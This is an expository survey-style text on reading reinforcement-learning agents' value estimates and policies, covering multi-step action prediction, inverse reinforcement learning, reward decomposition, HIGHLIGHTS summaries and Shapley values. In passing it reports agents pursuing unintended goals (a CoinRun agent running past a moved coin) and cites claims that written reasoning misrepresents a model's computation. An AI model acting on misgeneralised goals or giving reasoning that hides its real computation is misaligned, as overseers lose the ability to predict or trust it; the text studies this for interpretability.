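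The choice of test states also matters. At the robot's junction, the action depends on the difference between the two Q-values, while V depends largely on their overall level. If left tends to be much better than right in good places, V and the difference vary together and a regression can't separate them well. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein recommend varying the rewards so that the sum and difference of the action values are uncorrelated. In their simulations, 47% of true value neurons then responded to the sum, compared with 6% of policy neurons, which is close to the 5% expected by chance. A researcher can do something similar with an artificial agent by building junctions where both corridors are good, both are bad, or only one is good.

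Even a high score would show only that the values and the policy agree in the states tested. The CoinRun agent's critic and actor seemed to agree until the agent walked through the wall.

### Changing the target or the agent

Another useful approach is to treat the outputs as the target and test which features of the state change them. One might close a door in the left-hand corridor and record how far V and the probability of going left fall. This needs a comparison with a change of similar size that shouldn't matter, such as repainting the wall. If someone fits a model to predict V from features, its accuracy should be compared with that of always guessing the average V. When V stays between 4.6 and 4.8, a constant guess of 4.7 is accurate to within 0.1 without using any features.

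A surrogate can also help compare two agents, for example if it is fitted to one and tested on the other. Sampled actions are misleading for this comparison. If an agent gives three actions probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in a state, two identical copies of it will pick the same action there only 46% of the time, so 46% agreement in that state is no sign of a difference. It is better to compare the agents' probabilities in the same states, and to measure how much these vary between agents whose training differs only in the random seed.

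Rules that contain V transfer especially badly between agents. Reward shaping can lower V at the junction from 4.73 to 1.73 without changing the robot's behaviour, and a rule such as "if V is above 4, predict left" would then fail.

### Predicting several steps ahead

The action probabilities make the surrogate's other inputs redundant only for predicting the current action. The robot may go left with probability 0.73 at two junctions, although the left corridor leads to a charging point at one and to a dead end, where it must turn back, at the other. The value estimate V would probably differ between the junctions and could help predict what the robot does three steps later.

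*Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) is the main test of predicting an agent's behavior several steps ahead. It uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them. Chung and colleagues trained a neural network to predict an agent's next five actions from the current state and action, and counted a prediction as correct only if all five were right. In a second task, the network predicted whether the agent would step on a blue tile within five steps.

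The study covered three kinds of agent. MuZero and Thinker plan explicitly, by trying out sequences of moves in a learned model of the environment. DRC, a recurrent network, has no such model but behaves as if it plans, and it solves more levels when given extra time to compute. IMPALA is an actor-critic agent that shows no sign of planning.

One approach gave the predictor part of the agent's inner state as an extra input. For MuZero this was the sequence of moves it had explored most often, and for Thinker it was all the sequences it had simulated. For DRC it was the hidden state, and for IMPALA it was the output of its last convolutional layer. The baseline was the same predictor given only the state and action.

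MuZero's plan raised the accuracy from 40% to 87%. If errors were independent and equally likely at each step, accuracy per action would have risen from about 83% to 97%. The gain for DRC was moderate. For IMPALA, it was also moderate according to the paper, but minimal according to the conference slides by Chung and colleagues. On the blue-tile task, only the explicit planners' inner states helped, probably because the other agents ignored a tile that was irrelevant to their task.

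The other approach trained a separate world model, ran the agent inside it, and gave the simulated moves to the predictor. Chung and colleagues tried this with DRC and IMPALA, and it worked very well, even better than reading the plans of the explicit planners. This is less surprising than it sounds, because in a perfect world model the simulated agent draws its actions from the same policy as the real one. The approach therefore has the same circularity as the original proposal, spread over five steps, and it forecasts what the agent will do without explaining why.

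Simulation also depends on the quality of the world model. When the researchers used a smaller model, made the environment random or hid part of the state, predictions from inner states were generally more robust than predictions from simulation.

The experiment doesn't show that planning itself makes an agent easier to predict, because MuZero's inner state was already a list of intended moves, whereas the predictor had to decode any intended moves of DRC and IMPALA from hidden activations. The predictor also already had the state from which IMPALA's last layer is computed, so adding that layer could only make existing information easier to use. Nor does the experiment show how well V or the action probabilities would have predicted the next five moves. That would take conditional probing, which would compare a predictor given the state, action and action probabilities with one also given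 V.

### What has followed

Later work suggests that DRC's hidden state contains more information about its future actions than the moderate gain implied. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's activations. For each square of the board, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. They did far better than probes that received only the board, which rules out the possibility that the probes worked out the solution by themselves.

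Bush and colleagues also tested for causation, which prediction alone can't establish. They added the probes' directions to the agent's activations to make it take a longer route than usual. In the last layer, this worked in 98.8% of attempts to redirect the agent and 80.6% of attempts to redirect a box, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random probes.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) identifies individual channels in a DRC network that hold these plans. Some channels predict the next action almost perfectly but nothing beyond it, much like the action probabilities. Others predict moves more than ten steps ahead. Erasing the memory of the 59 channels that hold the plan cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen plan channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the number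 of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

Predictions over several steps should also be compared with a baseline that assumes the agent continues what it is already doing. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026) studied language-model agents that predict a partner's actions. Their average accuracy on the type of action fell by 16.0 points, more than a third of the original score, when they no longer got credit for naming the partner's ongoing action. *Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability* (2026) found a similar gap between present and future. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the agents' internal dynamics could be used to detect a current opportunity for contact with a score of 0.984, but to predict contact within the next five steps with a score of only 0.629. In another test, the full internal features scored 0.768, which would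 have looked like good evidence of foresight if features of the observation alone had not scored about 0.757.

Researchers now make such forecasts for reasoning models, which are language models that write out a chain of thought before answering. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) used linear probes on the activations at the end of each sentence to predict the probability of a later behaviour. The probes were much more accurate than random predictions or the dataset average. A stricter baseline would be a model given only the text, since the text may already make the behaviour obvious. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) instead trains a separate model to forecast behaviour from a single reasoning trajectory, without using the reasoning model's activations. The paper trains a forecaster rather than taking the reasoning at face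 value because, it argues, written reasoning often misrepresents the computation behind the answer.

Most of these predictors are networks or sets of weights, so even an accurate prediction doesn't include a readable reason. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) is an exception. Its method, ROTE, infers short programs, with conditions and stored states, that could have produced an agent's observed behaviour. ROTE predicted the actions of goal-directed language-model agents significantly better than the other models in the comparison. A person can read such a program, but it is a hypothesis based on behaviour, and a different program inside the agent could produce the same actions. Explanations of whole sequences are still rare in any form. Saulières counts only 13 works, the fewest for any target of explanation in the survey.

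## Can an agent's preferences be worked out from its outputs?

ROTE looks for a program that would produce an agent's behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the same behaviour and works out which reward function would have made it the best choice. A reward function would describe the robot's preferences better than the 5 and 4 at the junction, because one could use it to predict what the robot would do if the corridors changed. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) give this reason in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* for wanting the reward as well as a good imitation of the agent.

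Most researchers in this field assume that an observer sees only the agent's actions. Someone who can read the agent's outputs has its exact action probabilities and often a value estimate. For one idealised kind of agent, these are enough to calculate the reward.

### Recovering the reward from both outputs

The idealised agent maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. The bonus depends on the entropy of the policy, H = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is zero for an agent that always takes the same action and 0.58 for the robot at the junction. The agent's objective is

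E[ Σₜ γᵗ (r(sₜ,aₜ) + αH(sₜ)) ]

where α sets how much a unit of entropy is worth. An agent is soft-optimal if no other policy does better on this objective. Its values include the future bonuses, and three equations connect them to its policy:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)]

V(s) = α log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/α)

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/α)

The last equation is the softmax from the junction, with α as the temperature. Taking logarithms gives α log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), so the action probabilities of a soft-optimal agent reveal how far each action's value lies below V. If we then replace Q with the right-hand side of the first equation, we get a formula for the reward:

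r(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

At the junction, α is 1 and the Q-values are 5 and 4, so the soft value is log(e⁵ + e⁴) = 5.31. That is the ordinary value of 4.73 plus the entropy bonus of 0.58. Suppose that the left corridor leads to a state worth 5 and the right corridor to a state worth 4. With γ = 0.9,

r(left) = −0.31 + 5.31 − 0.9 × 5 = 0.5

r(right) = −1.31 + 5.31 − 0.9 × 4 = 0.4

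Left is ahead by 1 in total, of which 0.1 comes from the immediate reward and 0.9 from where the corridor leads.

### Why the action probabilities alone are not enough

Now suppose we have the action probabilities but no value estimate, and we set V to zero in the formula for every state. The rewards are then the logarithms of the probabilities, −0.31 for left and −1.31 for right. The whole difference between the actions is now in the immediate reward, as if the robot liked turning left for its own sake and didn't care where the corridor went. A soft-optimal robot with these rewards would still go left with probability 0.73.

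The same thing works with any function v in place of V. If we define the rewards by the formula, r(s,a) + γE[v(s′)] equals α log π(a|s) + v(s). Putting this into the equation for the soft value gives

α log Σₐ exp(log π(a|s) + v(s)/α) = v(s) + α log Σₐ π(a|s) = v(s)

because the probabilities add up to 1. So v satisfies the equation that defines the agent's values. Cao and colleagues prove that no other function does. If the agent's true values differed from v, the largest gap between them could be no more than γ times itself, which is possible only if the gap is zero. The agent's values are therefore v, and its optimal policy is the π we started with.

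Counting the unknowns gives the same conclusion. With n states and k actions, a reward function consists of nk numbers. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so across all states they supply only n(k − 1) independent numbers. The n missing numbers are the values, one for each state.

This matters when the robot's surroundings change. Suppose someone swaps the corridors, so that left now leads where right used to, and the robot relearns the best policy. Assume again that it never returns to the junction, so the values of the two next states stay the same. The table shows the predictions of three reward functions that each fit the original behaviour perfectly.

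| Values assumed after left and right | Rewards for left and right | Probability of left before the swap | Probability of left after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 4 | 0.5 and 0.4 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 0 and 0 | −0.31 and −1.31 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 6 and 4 | −0.4 and 0.4 | 0.73 | 0.07 |

In the bottom row, the robot accepts an immediate loss by going left for the sake of what comes later. We can't tell it apart from a robot that simply likes left turns by looking at the 0.73.

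Cao and colleagues point out that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a popular method for inferring an agent's preferences, as commonly formulated in effect treats the value function as constant, and so assumes the agent is short-sighted. The reward function it infers may therefore represent a preference for distant outcomes as part of the immediate reward.

### Reward shaping and second environments

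The ambiguity has the same form as the reward shaping at the junction. If we write v as V − Φ, the recovered reward is r(s,a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s), the original reward plus a shaping term. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that such terms leave the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. For an agent without an entropy bonus, many other rewards also fit, since they only have to make the chosen action optimal. A soft-optimal agent's action probabilities determine the differences in value between actions, so in a single environment only the shaping term is left undetermined.

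Shaping does not change behavior in any environment, but the rows of the table disagree after the swap because the table ties each reward to turning left or right. A shaping term depends instead on the state the robot reaches, so the term for going left changes when the corridors do. If we let the rewards depend on the next state, the robots in the top two rows both go left with probability 0.31 after the swap, and no change of corridors will make them behave differently. It's then hard to see what it would mean for their preferences to differ.

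*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) makes a similar distinction for agents without an entropy bonus whose rewards depend only on the state. Some ambiguity is a matter of units. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states, for example, lead to the same choices in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. A constant reward fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good, so no experiment can rule it out. (An entropy bonus removes this last problem if every state has the same number of actions, since a soft-optimal agent with constant reward would choose at random.) The remaining ambiguity comes from seeing the agent in too few environments, and an experimenter who can design environments freely needs only a small number of them to remove it.

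Cao and colleagues show that a soft-optimal agent's policies in two environments can determine its reward up to a constant. The agent must have the same reward in both environments, and the environments must differ in the right way, either in their discount factor or in what the actions do. The constant can't be determined because it doesn't affect the agent's choices. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, for example, adding 1 to every reward raises every value by 10 and changes no choice. If the environments are too similar, small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the inferred reward.

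These results assume that the agent is optimal in each environment, which for a trained network means retraining it after each change. People who move a coin or swap a corridor usually test the network without retraining it. Its behaviour shows how the learned policy carries over to a new situation, which may be more interesting than the reward. But the theorems no longer guarantee that a single reward function accounts for its choices both before and after the change.

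### What a critic adds, and when the formula fails

An agent's critic appears to supply the missing numbers. If V is exact and we know α, γ and the environment's dynamics, the formula gives one reward function without a second environment. For a soft-optimal agent in its training environment, this is the reward its designers chose, which they already have. The calculation is more useful to them as a check on the agent's outputs. If the recovered reward is far from the one they wrote, the action probabilities and value estimates don't fit together as the formula requires.

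The gap between Q-values implied by a PPO agent's action probabilities would often differ from the true gap, because PPO does not normally produce soft-optimal agents. Its entropy bonus is optional and usually small, and the standard version rewards randomness only in the current state, not in future states. The action probabilities then depend heavily on when training stopped. If the robot has reached a probability of 0.99 for left, the formula with α = 1 implies a gap of 4.6, although the true gap is 1. If α is instead set to 0.01, a typical PPO entropy coefficient, and the robot still goes left with probability 0.73, the implied gap is 0.01.

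The critic also usually estimates the wrong quantity, because ordinary value leaves out the entropy bonuses. Using 4.73 instead of 5.31 at the junction lowers both recovered rewards by 0.58, to −0.08 and −0.18. Their order stays the same here, but it may change if leaving out the bonuses affects the values of the next states unequally, for example because one corridor leads to many more junctions where the robot acts randomly.

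Small errors in the value estimate can reverse the order of the recovered rewards. If the critic overestimates the value of the state at the end of the left corridor by 0.2, the recovered reward for left falls from 0.5 to 0.32, below the 0.4 for right. Ilyas and colleagues found that learned critics can be off by far more than that.

None of this would be visible in the result, because the formula turns any policy and any value function into a reward that makes them consistent. In CoinRun, where the critic's estimate peaked at the wall and the actor kept going, the formula would produce a large reward for leaving the wall. Neither the actor nor the critic learned such a reward. One would have to assume it to explain why the agent leaves the place with the highest estimated value.

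When an observer has to estimate the action probabilities from behaviour, errors in those estimates carry over into the estimated reward. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats this as a central problem. Rare actions are especially difficult because the reward estimate depends on the logarithm of the probability. An action with a probability of 0.01 may well not occur in 100 visits to a state, in which case its estimated probability is zero and its estimated reward is minus infinity. Reading the probabilities from the network avoids this problem but does not address the critic.

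### Separating preference from ability

Researchers who look for preferences in trained agents usually try to recover less than a complete reward function. In *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021) try to tell whether two agents act differently because they have different preferences or because one is less competent.

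They let one agent act until it reaches a state where the other would choose a different action. From there, each agent follows its own policy for up to ten steps. The disagreement counts as a difference of preference if it meets three conditions:

- Both agents are confident. Each agent's confidence is the largest probability in a softmax over its Q-values, and the average of the two must exceed 0.8.
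- They value the starting state similarly. The value is the highest Q-value, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the two values must differ by less than 0.1.
- Each values the state it ends up in about as highly as the other values its own, again to within 0.1.

The idea is that two competent agents should expect about the same success and achieve it, each in its own way. If one ends up much less satisfied by its own estimate, the two probably differ in ability.

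Gajcin and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that has to merge into a lane with another car in it. All the agents were DQNs, so their Q-values determined their choices. The reward was a weighted sum of features such as distance from the other car and progress along the road. The researchers compared a cautious agent, whose weight on progress was zero, with agents whose weights on progress ranged from 1 to 4.

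The method counted 927 of 2,756 disagreements as differences of preference when the weight was 4, 216 of 2,464 when it was 3, 182 of 2,779 when it was 2, and none of 1,490 when it was 1. The cars' driving fits this pattern, since the agent with a weight of 1 merged behind the other car, as the cautious agent did, while those with higher weights sped up and merged in front. The method also found no differences of preference among 8,753 disagreements between agents trained on the same reward, or among 9,698 disagreements with agents that had received only a tenth of the training.

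The zeros are reassuring, but the count doesn't measure the strength of a preference well. It rose fivefold between weights of 2 and 4, although all of those agents merged in front. The confidence score also depends on the units of reward. An agent reaches 0.8 when the value of its best action is 2.8 higher than that of four equal alternatives, so multiplying every reward by ten would make the same agent look far more confident. Reward shaping could likewise change the values of the starting and final states, and therefore the classification, without changing what either car does.

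The final output is a list of features whose average differed between the states the two agents reached. For example, the cautious agent "prefers" lower speed and a position further back. Gajcin and colleagues checked only that the number of detected differences matched the cars' general driving style. They did not test whether these lists predict choices not used to produce them.

### Which objects maze agents pursue

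A much larger study, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), does test its predictions on new choices. Brown and Young trained 298 PPO agents to find an object in small random mazes. An agent received 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for every other step. The goal always had the same colour and shape within a stage of training, for example a red cross. Some agents went through a second stage with a different goal. Some mazes also contained a distractor object that did not affect the reward.

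An agent trained to find a red cross earns the same return whether it prefers red things or crosses. To tell such preferences apart, Brown and Young placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They used all 276 pairs of 24 objects, which included colours and shapes the agents had never had as goals. Each agent got 100 episodes with each pair.

They summarised the results with Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Each object gets a score, and the probability that the agent reaches A before B depends only on the difference:

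P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

Here V_A is an object's score and is unrelated to the critic. An object with a 200-point lead is chosen over the other with probability 0.76. The equation is the softmax from the junction example, applied to outcomes instead of single moves. It can easily fail to fit an agent's choices. For example, no set of scores would fit an agent that usually chose A over B, B over C and C over A.

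Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the favoured object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, compared with 50% for guessing. This is good evidence that the agents had consistent preferences between objects, although nothing in their training required it. The test did not use new objects, since each agent had already encountered both objects of a held-out pair in other pairs.

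The preferences were less predictable from the reward. Shape generally mattered more than colour, and an agent trained on red crosses strongly favoured crosses over red objects, but one trained on red diamonds strongly favoured red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Earlier goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still pursued blue objects and diamonds. Neither had earned it any reward in the second stage, so even perfectly recovering that stage's reward would not reveal these preferences.

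Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone. It gives each colour and shape a value and simulates how training on each goal would change those values. Its 57 parameters are shared by all the agents. With a quarter of the training histories held out, its predictions had an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.153 from the agents' actual choices, compared with 0.368 for a model that gives equal odds to each object and to reaching neither. A version that used only the last stage of training did worse, at 0.207. When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, the full model still predicted the choices of agents with two stages fairly well, with a divergence of 0.185, compared with 0.378 for equal odds.

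The paper also reports that the model correctly identifies the favoured object 87.7% or 79.0% of the time, depending on whether the calculation includes episodes where the agent reached neither object. Those figures come from the data used to fit the model, so they aren't comparable with the 89.7% for the Elo scores. With only one agent per training history, it is also hard to tell how much a preference depends on the random seed.

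These scores come from the agents' behaviour, not their value estimates. Every agent had a critic that shared its image-processing layers with the actor, so it would be easy to check whether V ranks the objects in the same order. The CoinRun results are a reason not to assume that it does.

### Fitting values to a language model's choices

Language-model agents often have no critic whose value estimates can be read. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct a value function from the activations of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model moved through a nine-by-nine text grid, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The data covered 200 attempts and 3,194 decisions.

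For each state, the researchers averaged the model's activations over all its visits. They then fitted a value g(s) as a weighted sum of these averages, choosing the weights that best explained the model's moves under the rule

P(a|s) = exp(g(s_a)) / Σ_b exp(g(s_b))

where s_a is the state that move a leads to. The rule gives moves no reward of their own, so it attributes the entire difference between two moves to the states they lead to. At the robot's junction, it would put the end of the left corridor one point above the end of the right one. Setting V to zero did the opposite and put the whole difference into the turn itself.

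On states not used in fitting, the value function predicted 45.2% of the moves the model made after reasoning and 29.2% of the moves the researchers forced it to make before any reasoning. Guessing at random among the four possible moves would be right 25% of the time. The forced moves were very unevenly distributed, so always predicting the most common one might well have beaten 29.2%.

The activations contain the information needed to choose good moves. In a separate test on a grid with four rooms, Okcu and colleagues fitted the same kind of value function to the moves of a perfect planner. It predicted 96.0% of the planner's moves, while the function fitted to the model's moves predicted 45.4% of them. They see this as a gap between what the model represents and what it does.

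Part of the difference may have a simpler cause. A planner gives one label per state, while the language model samples its reasoning and can make different moves in the same state. This lowers the maximum accuracy of any prediction based on the state, and averaging the activations over visits discards what was specific to each piece of reasoning. That reasoning matters, because the probability of the move the model eventually made rose from an average of 0.35 in the first tenth of the text to 0.92 in the last quarter, so an action preference read from this agent depends on the point in the text at which it is read.

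When the researchers inserted the claim that the second-favourite move was correct, the model switched to it every time if the probability of its eventual move was below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases if it was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the favoured move only 9.6% of the time. By contrast, pushing the activations in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random push. Other edits might work better, but these results give no reason to think that the model chooses by comparing anything like g.

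Okcu and colleagues caution that g is not the model's true value function and that only its ranking of the available moves is meaningful. Even that ranking depends on the assumption that the model's moves reflect its preferences. In three decisions they examined closely, the model moved into a wall even though it answered correctly, when asked, that the way was blocked. A move into a wall leaves the agent where it is, so the fitting procedure has to treat each of these mistakes as a preference for standing still.

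## What can be read from the value estimates without a surrogate?

When people fit a value function to an agent's choices, they interpret its mistakes as preferences. Many agents already have value estimates that people can examine instead. They can split an estimate by type of reward, use it to find the moments when a choice matters, or work out how much each feature of the state contributes to it.

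### Splitting the value by kind of reward

The Q-values of 5 and 4 at the robot's junction don't show what the reward is for. Reward decomposition deals with this by keeping different kinds of reward apart during training. Designers often build a reward by adding up several terms, or components. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, train the agent to learn a separate Q-value for each component c:

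R(s,a) = Σ_c R_c(s,a)

Q(s,a) = Σ_c Q_c(s,a)

The agent still picks the action with the highest total. To explain why it took one action and not another, one subtracts the second action's Q-values from the first's, component by component. Suppose the robot earns reward for charging and pays a cost for the distance it travels:

| | Charging | Travel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 7 | −2 | 5 |
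| Right | 4.5 | −0.5 | 4 |
| Difference | 2.5 | −1.5 | 1 |

The robot goes left because its expected reward from charging is 2.5 higher there, which outweighs the extra travel penalty of 1.5. We can also use the table to estimate what would have changed the choice. If the designers doubled the travel penalty and the robot still acted the same way after the junction, the totals would be 3 for left and 3.5 for right, so the robot would go right.

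A reward with ten components gives ten differences, which are hard to take in. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps the fewest advantages of the chosen action that together outweigh all its disadvantages. Suppose left has advantages of 2, 1.5 and 0.2 and disadvantages of 2.2 and 0.5. The disadvantages add up to 2.7, so the explanation keeps the advantages of 2 and 1.5. It also includes the disadvantage of 2.2, which would outweigh the advantage of 2 alone, to show why both advantages are necessary. The reader sees three reasons instead of five.

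The components are only useful if they all predict the same behaviour. An earlier method, HRA, trains each component as if the agent would spend the rest of the episode pursuing that component alone. Suppose the left corridor ends at a second junction, where the robot can either charge for a reward of 6 or deliver a parcel for a reward of 5. HRA would value this junction at 11, which no policy can earn. The method that Juozapaitis and colleagues use, drQ, first finds the action a⁺ with the highest total in the next state, and then moves every component towards

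r_c + γQ_c(s′,a⁺)

The robot would charge, so the components are 6 for charging and 0 for delivery. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that the components converge to the correct values when the agent stores them in a table. The proof doesn't extend to neural networks.

A network version of drQ was tested in CliffWorld, a grid with cliffs, a monster, gold and treasure that is small enough to calculate the exact values. Over five runs, the average error of drQ's components fell to nearly zero, while HRA's stayed large. The HRA agent also got stuck in the square below the treasure, where it walked into a wall until the episode ended. Its decomposed values explain this behavior, because they included future gold for every move except the one that would take the treasure and end the episode. The test was easy for drQ, though, because its network had one input per square and was little more than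 a table.

These agents select actions by the sum of the components, so the differences explain the choice as well as the expected outcome. Juozapaitis and colleagues limit the method to agents that learn Q-functions, so the objection that a critic need not determine the actor's choices doesn't apply. But the components are limited to those the designers listed. In CoinRun the only reward is for the coin, so a decomposed value would attribute the high estimate beside the wall to "coin".

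*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) extends the idea to actor-critic agents. Its main example is soft actor-critic, which trains the actor to favour actions with high Q-values. The decomposed version matched or outperformed the original in every environment tested. The paper also introduces a metric for each component's influence on the agent's decisions. The metric requires a Q-function, so it reliably describes the actor's decisions only if the actor has learned to follow that function. The paper warns that value estimates are the agent's beliefs and not ground truth, but this warning does not cover the possibility that the actor ignores accurate estimates.

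### Decomposed returns for an agent already trained

Designers have to build reward decomposition into the agent from the start. *CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2024) produces a similar breakdown for an already-trained agent. It is meant for controllers in computer networks, where operators don't want to risk worse performance by changing the training. One of its two test agents controls video streaming by picking the quality of the next few seconds of video. This agent's reward combines picture quality, a penalty for changes in quality and a penalty for stalling.

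CrystalBox runs the finished agent in a simulator. Each run starts in a state s with an action a and then follows the agent's policy. The program adds up the discounted reward for each component separately:

y_c = Σ_k γᵏ r_c(s_{t+k}, a_{t+k})

These totals are the training targets for a new network, which learns to predict them from s and a by minimising

L = Σ_c w_c (Q̂_c(s,a) − y_c)²

where w_c is the weight of each component in the loss. Like a critic trained on full returns, the network learns the average. Some runs begin with an exploratory action, so that the network also learns about actions the agent rarely takes. The simulator replays recorded network conditions because researchers can't yet model future conditions well.

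Patel and colleagues tested the predictions on recordings they had held out from training. For all three components of both agents, the errors were smaller than those of two baselines that ran simulations when a question was asked. This was true both for the actions the agents took and for alternatives. CrystalBox answered in less than 10 milliseconds, and the baselines took between 50 and 250. Training the controller and the predictor together made at least one of them worse.

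Patel and colleagues use "fidelity" to mean how accurately the network predicts returns, not how often it matches the agent's choices. If the agent is bad enough, a perfect forecast could rank some other action above the agent's choice in every state.

CrystalBox therefore explains only the expected outcome. The controller never uses the predictions, and the method would produce an equally detailed breakdown for a controller that picked the video quality at random. Patel and colleagues avoid part of the objection about critics by not using the agent's critic. Their targets come from what the actor does, so a critic's errors can't distort them. To get from outcomes to reasons, they assume that a controller selects actions to maximise future returns.

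For a well-trained controller in familiar conditions, this premise is often close enough to true. For example, the streaming controller chose medium quality in one state and high quality in another that looked almost the same. LIME, a popular method for finding influential features, listed much the same features for both. CrystalBox predicted a stalling penalty for high quality in the first state but not in the second, which plausibly explains the different choices. The premise fails for the CoinRun agent after the researchers moved the coin. Measured returns would show that running past the coin earns nothing, but not why the agent does it. A description of where the agent expects to end up might be more helpful there. Saulières counts 16 works that explain agents by expected states, compared with 10 that use expected rewards.

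Changing the reward gives better evidence about the choice. Patel and colleagues looked at states in which the streaming controller lowered the quality even though conditions seemed good. When stalling had a weight of 100 in the reward, the predicted difference between lowering the quality and keeping it was usually largest for the stalling component. At weights of 25 and 10, the controller lowered the quality less often in such states, which suggests that the stalling penalty had influenced it. Stalling also had the largest difference less often, but this is weaker evidence, since a smaller weight presumably shrinks the stalling component even if the controller's behavior stays the same.

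An operator who only wants a warning of upcoming problems can use a forecast whether or not it influenced the controller. CrystalBox detected most large quality drops and long stalls with few false alarms, while the simulation baselines missed every long stall.

### Finding the moments that matter

An episode can contain thousands of choices, and a person can't study them all. HIGHLIGHTS, a method that Amir and Amir introduced in 2018, makes a short summary of the agent's behaviour from its most important states. The importance of a state is the gap between its best and worst Q-values:

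I(s) = maxₐ Q(s,a) − minₐ Q(s,a)

At the robot's junction, the gap is 1. If the robot could also fall down a staircase there, with a Q-value of −20, the gap would be 25. A large gap means that the agent estimates at least one available action to be much worse than the best one, assuming it follows its usual policy afterwards. It doesn't mean that the choice was difficult or that the agent nearly got it wrong. With Q-values of 5, 4.9 and −20, the state ranks as highly important even though the two best actions are almost equally good.

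Errors in the Q-values tend to make the gap too large. Suppose four actions are each worth exactly 5, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The true gap is 0, but the expected gap between the estimates is about 2.1, twice the gap at the junction. With the 18 actions of a full Atari controller, it is about 3.6. HIGHLIGHTS picks the largest gaps from many states, so it will favour states where the errors are large. The estimate for the worst action is especially doubtful, because a trained agent rarely takes that action and so has little data about it.

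An error can also hide an important moment. If the robot has not learned that the staircase is dangerous and gives it a Q-value of 4, the gap is only 1. The summary may then leave out the moments before a fall, which are probably the ones a person most needs to see.

The gap between Q-values measures how much the expected outcome depends on the action, but it doesn't explain why the agent chose its action. The objection about critics matters less here than for the other methods, because the summary shows what the agent did, and wrong Q-values only make the selection of scenes misleading. For a PPO agent, someone would first have to estimate the Q-values, and even then a large gap would not show that the actor responds to the danger.

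*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) combined HIGHLIGHTS with reward decomposition to add reasons to the summary. Participants in the study generally found reward decomposition the more useful of the two for identifying an agent's priorities.

### Dividing a number among the features

To find out which features of the state matter, researchers often use Shapley values. These come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the n features of a state, and the share of feature i is

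φᵢ = Σ_C [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

The sum runs over every set C of other features, |C| is the number of features in C, and v(C) is the quantity of interest when only the features in C are known. In other words, feature i's share is the average change in this quantity when feature i is revealed, taken over all possible orders of revealing the features one at a time. Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total change, features with the same effect get equal shares, features with no effect get zero, and the shares of a weighted sum of games are the weighted sum of the shares.

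The Shapley formula doesn't determine which quantity to divide. Some researchers had applied it to the policy and others to the value function. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) showed that neither application explains the agent's performance, and proposed a third calculation that does. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) treats all three within one framework.

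The example is a self-driving car that passes two junctions. The sign at the first points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, and the sign at the second points left and gives a distance of 2 miles. Every move has a reward of -1, and reaching the destination has a reward of 10, so the car's return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. At the first junction, both turns lead to the destination by equally long routes. At the second, a right turn takes the car off the map and ends the trip.

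If the car knows neither feature, its policy turns right with probability 0.5, the average over the two junctions. Either feature is enough to identify the junction. At the first junction, the first feature revealed therefore raises the probability to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each feature gets (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25.

The shares for performance are based on the return the car would earn if it acted on partial information at one junction and normally everywhere else. At the first junction, it earns 8 whichever way it turns, so both features get a share of zero. At the second, a random turn is equally likely to earn 9 or −1, which averages 4. Knowing either feature raises this to 9, so the two features split the gain of 5 equally and get 2.5 each.

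For the value estimate, the car's behaviour stays the same and only the forecast changes. The forecast is 8.5 when neither feature is known. Knowing either feature lowers it to 8 at the first junction and raises it to 9 at the second.

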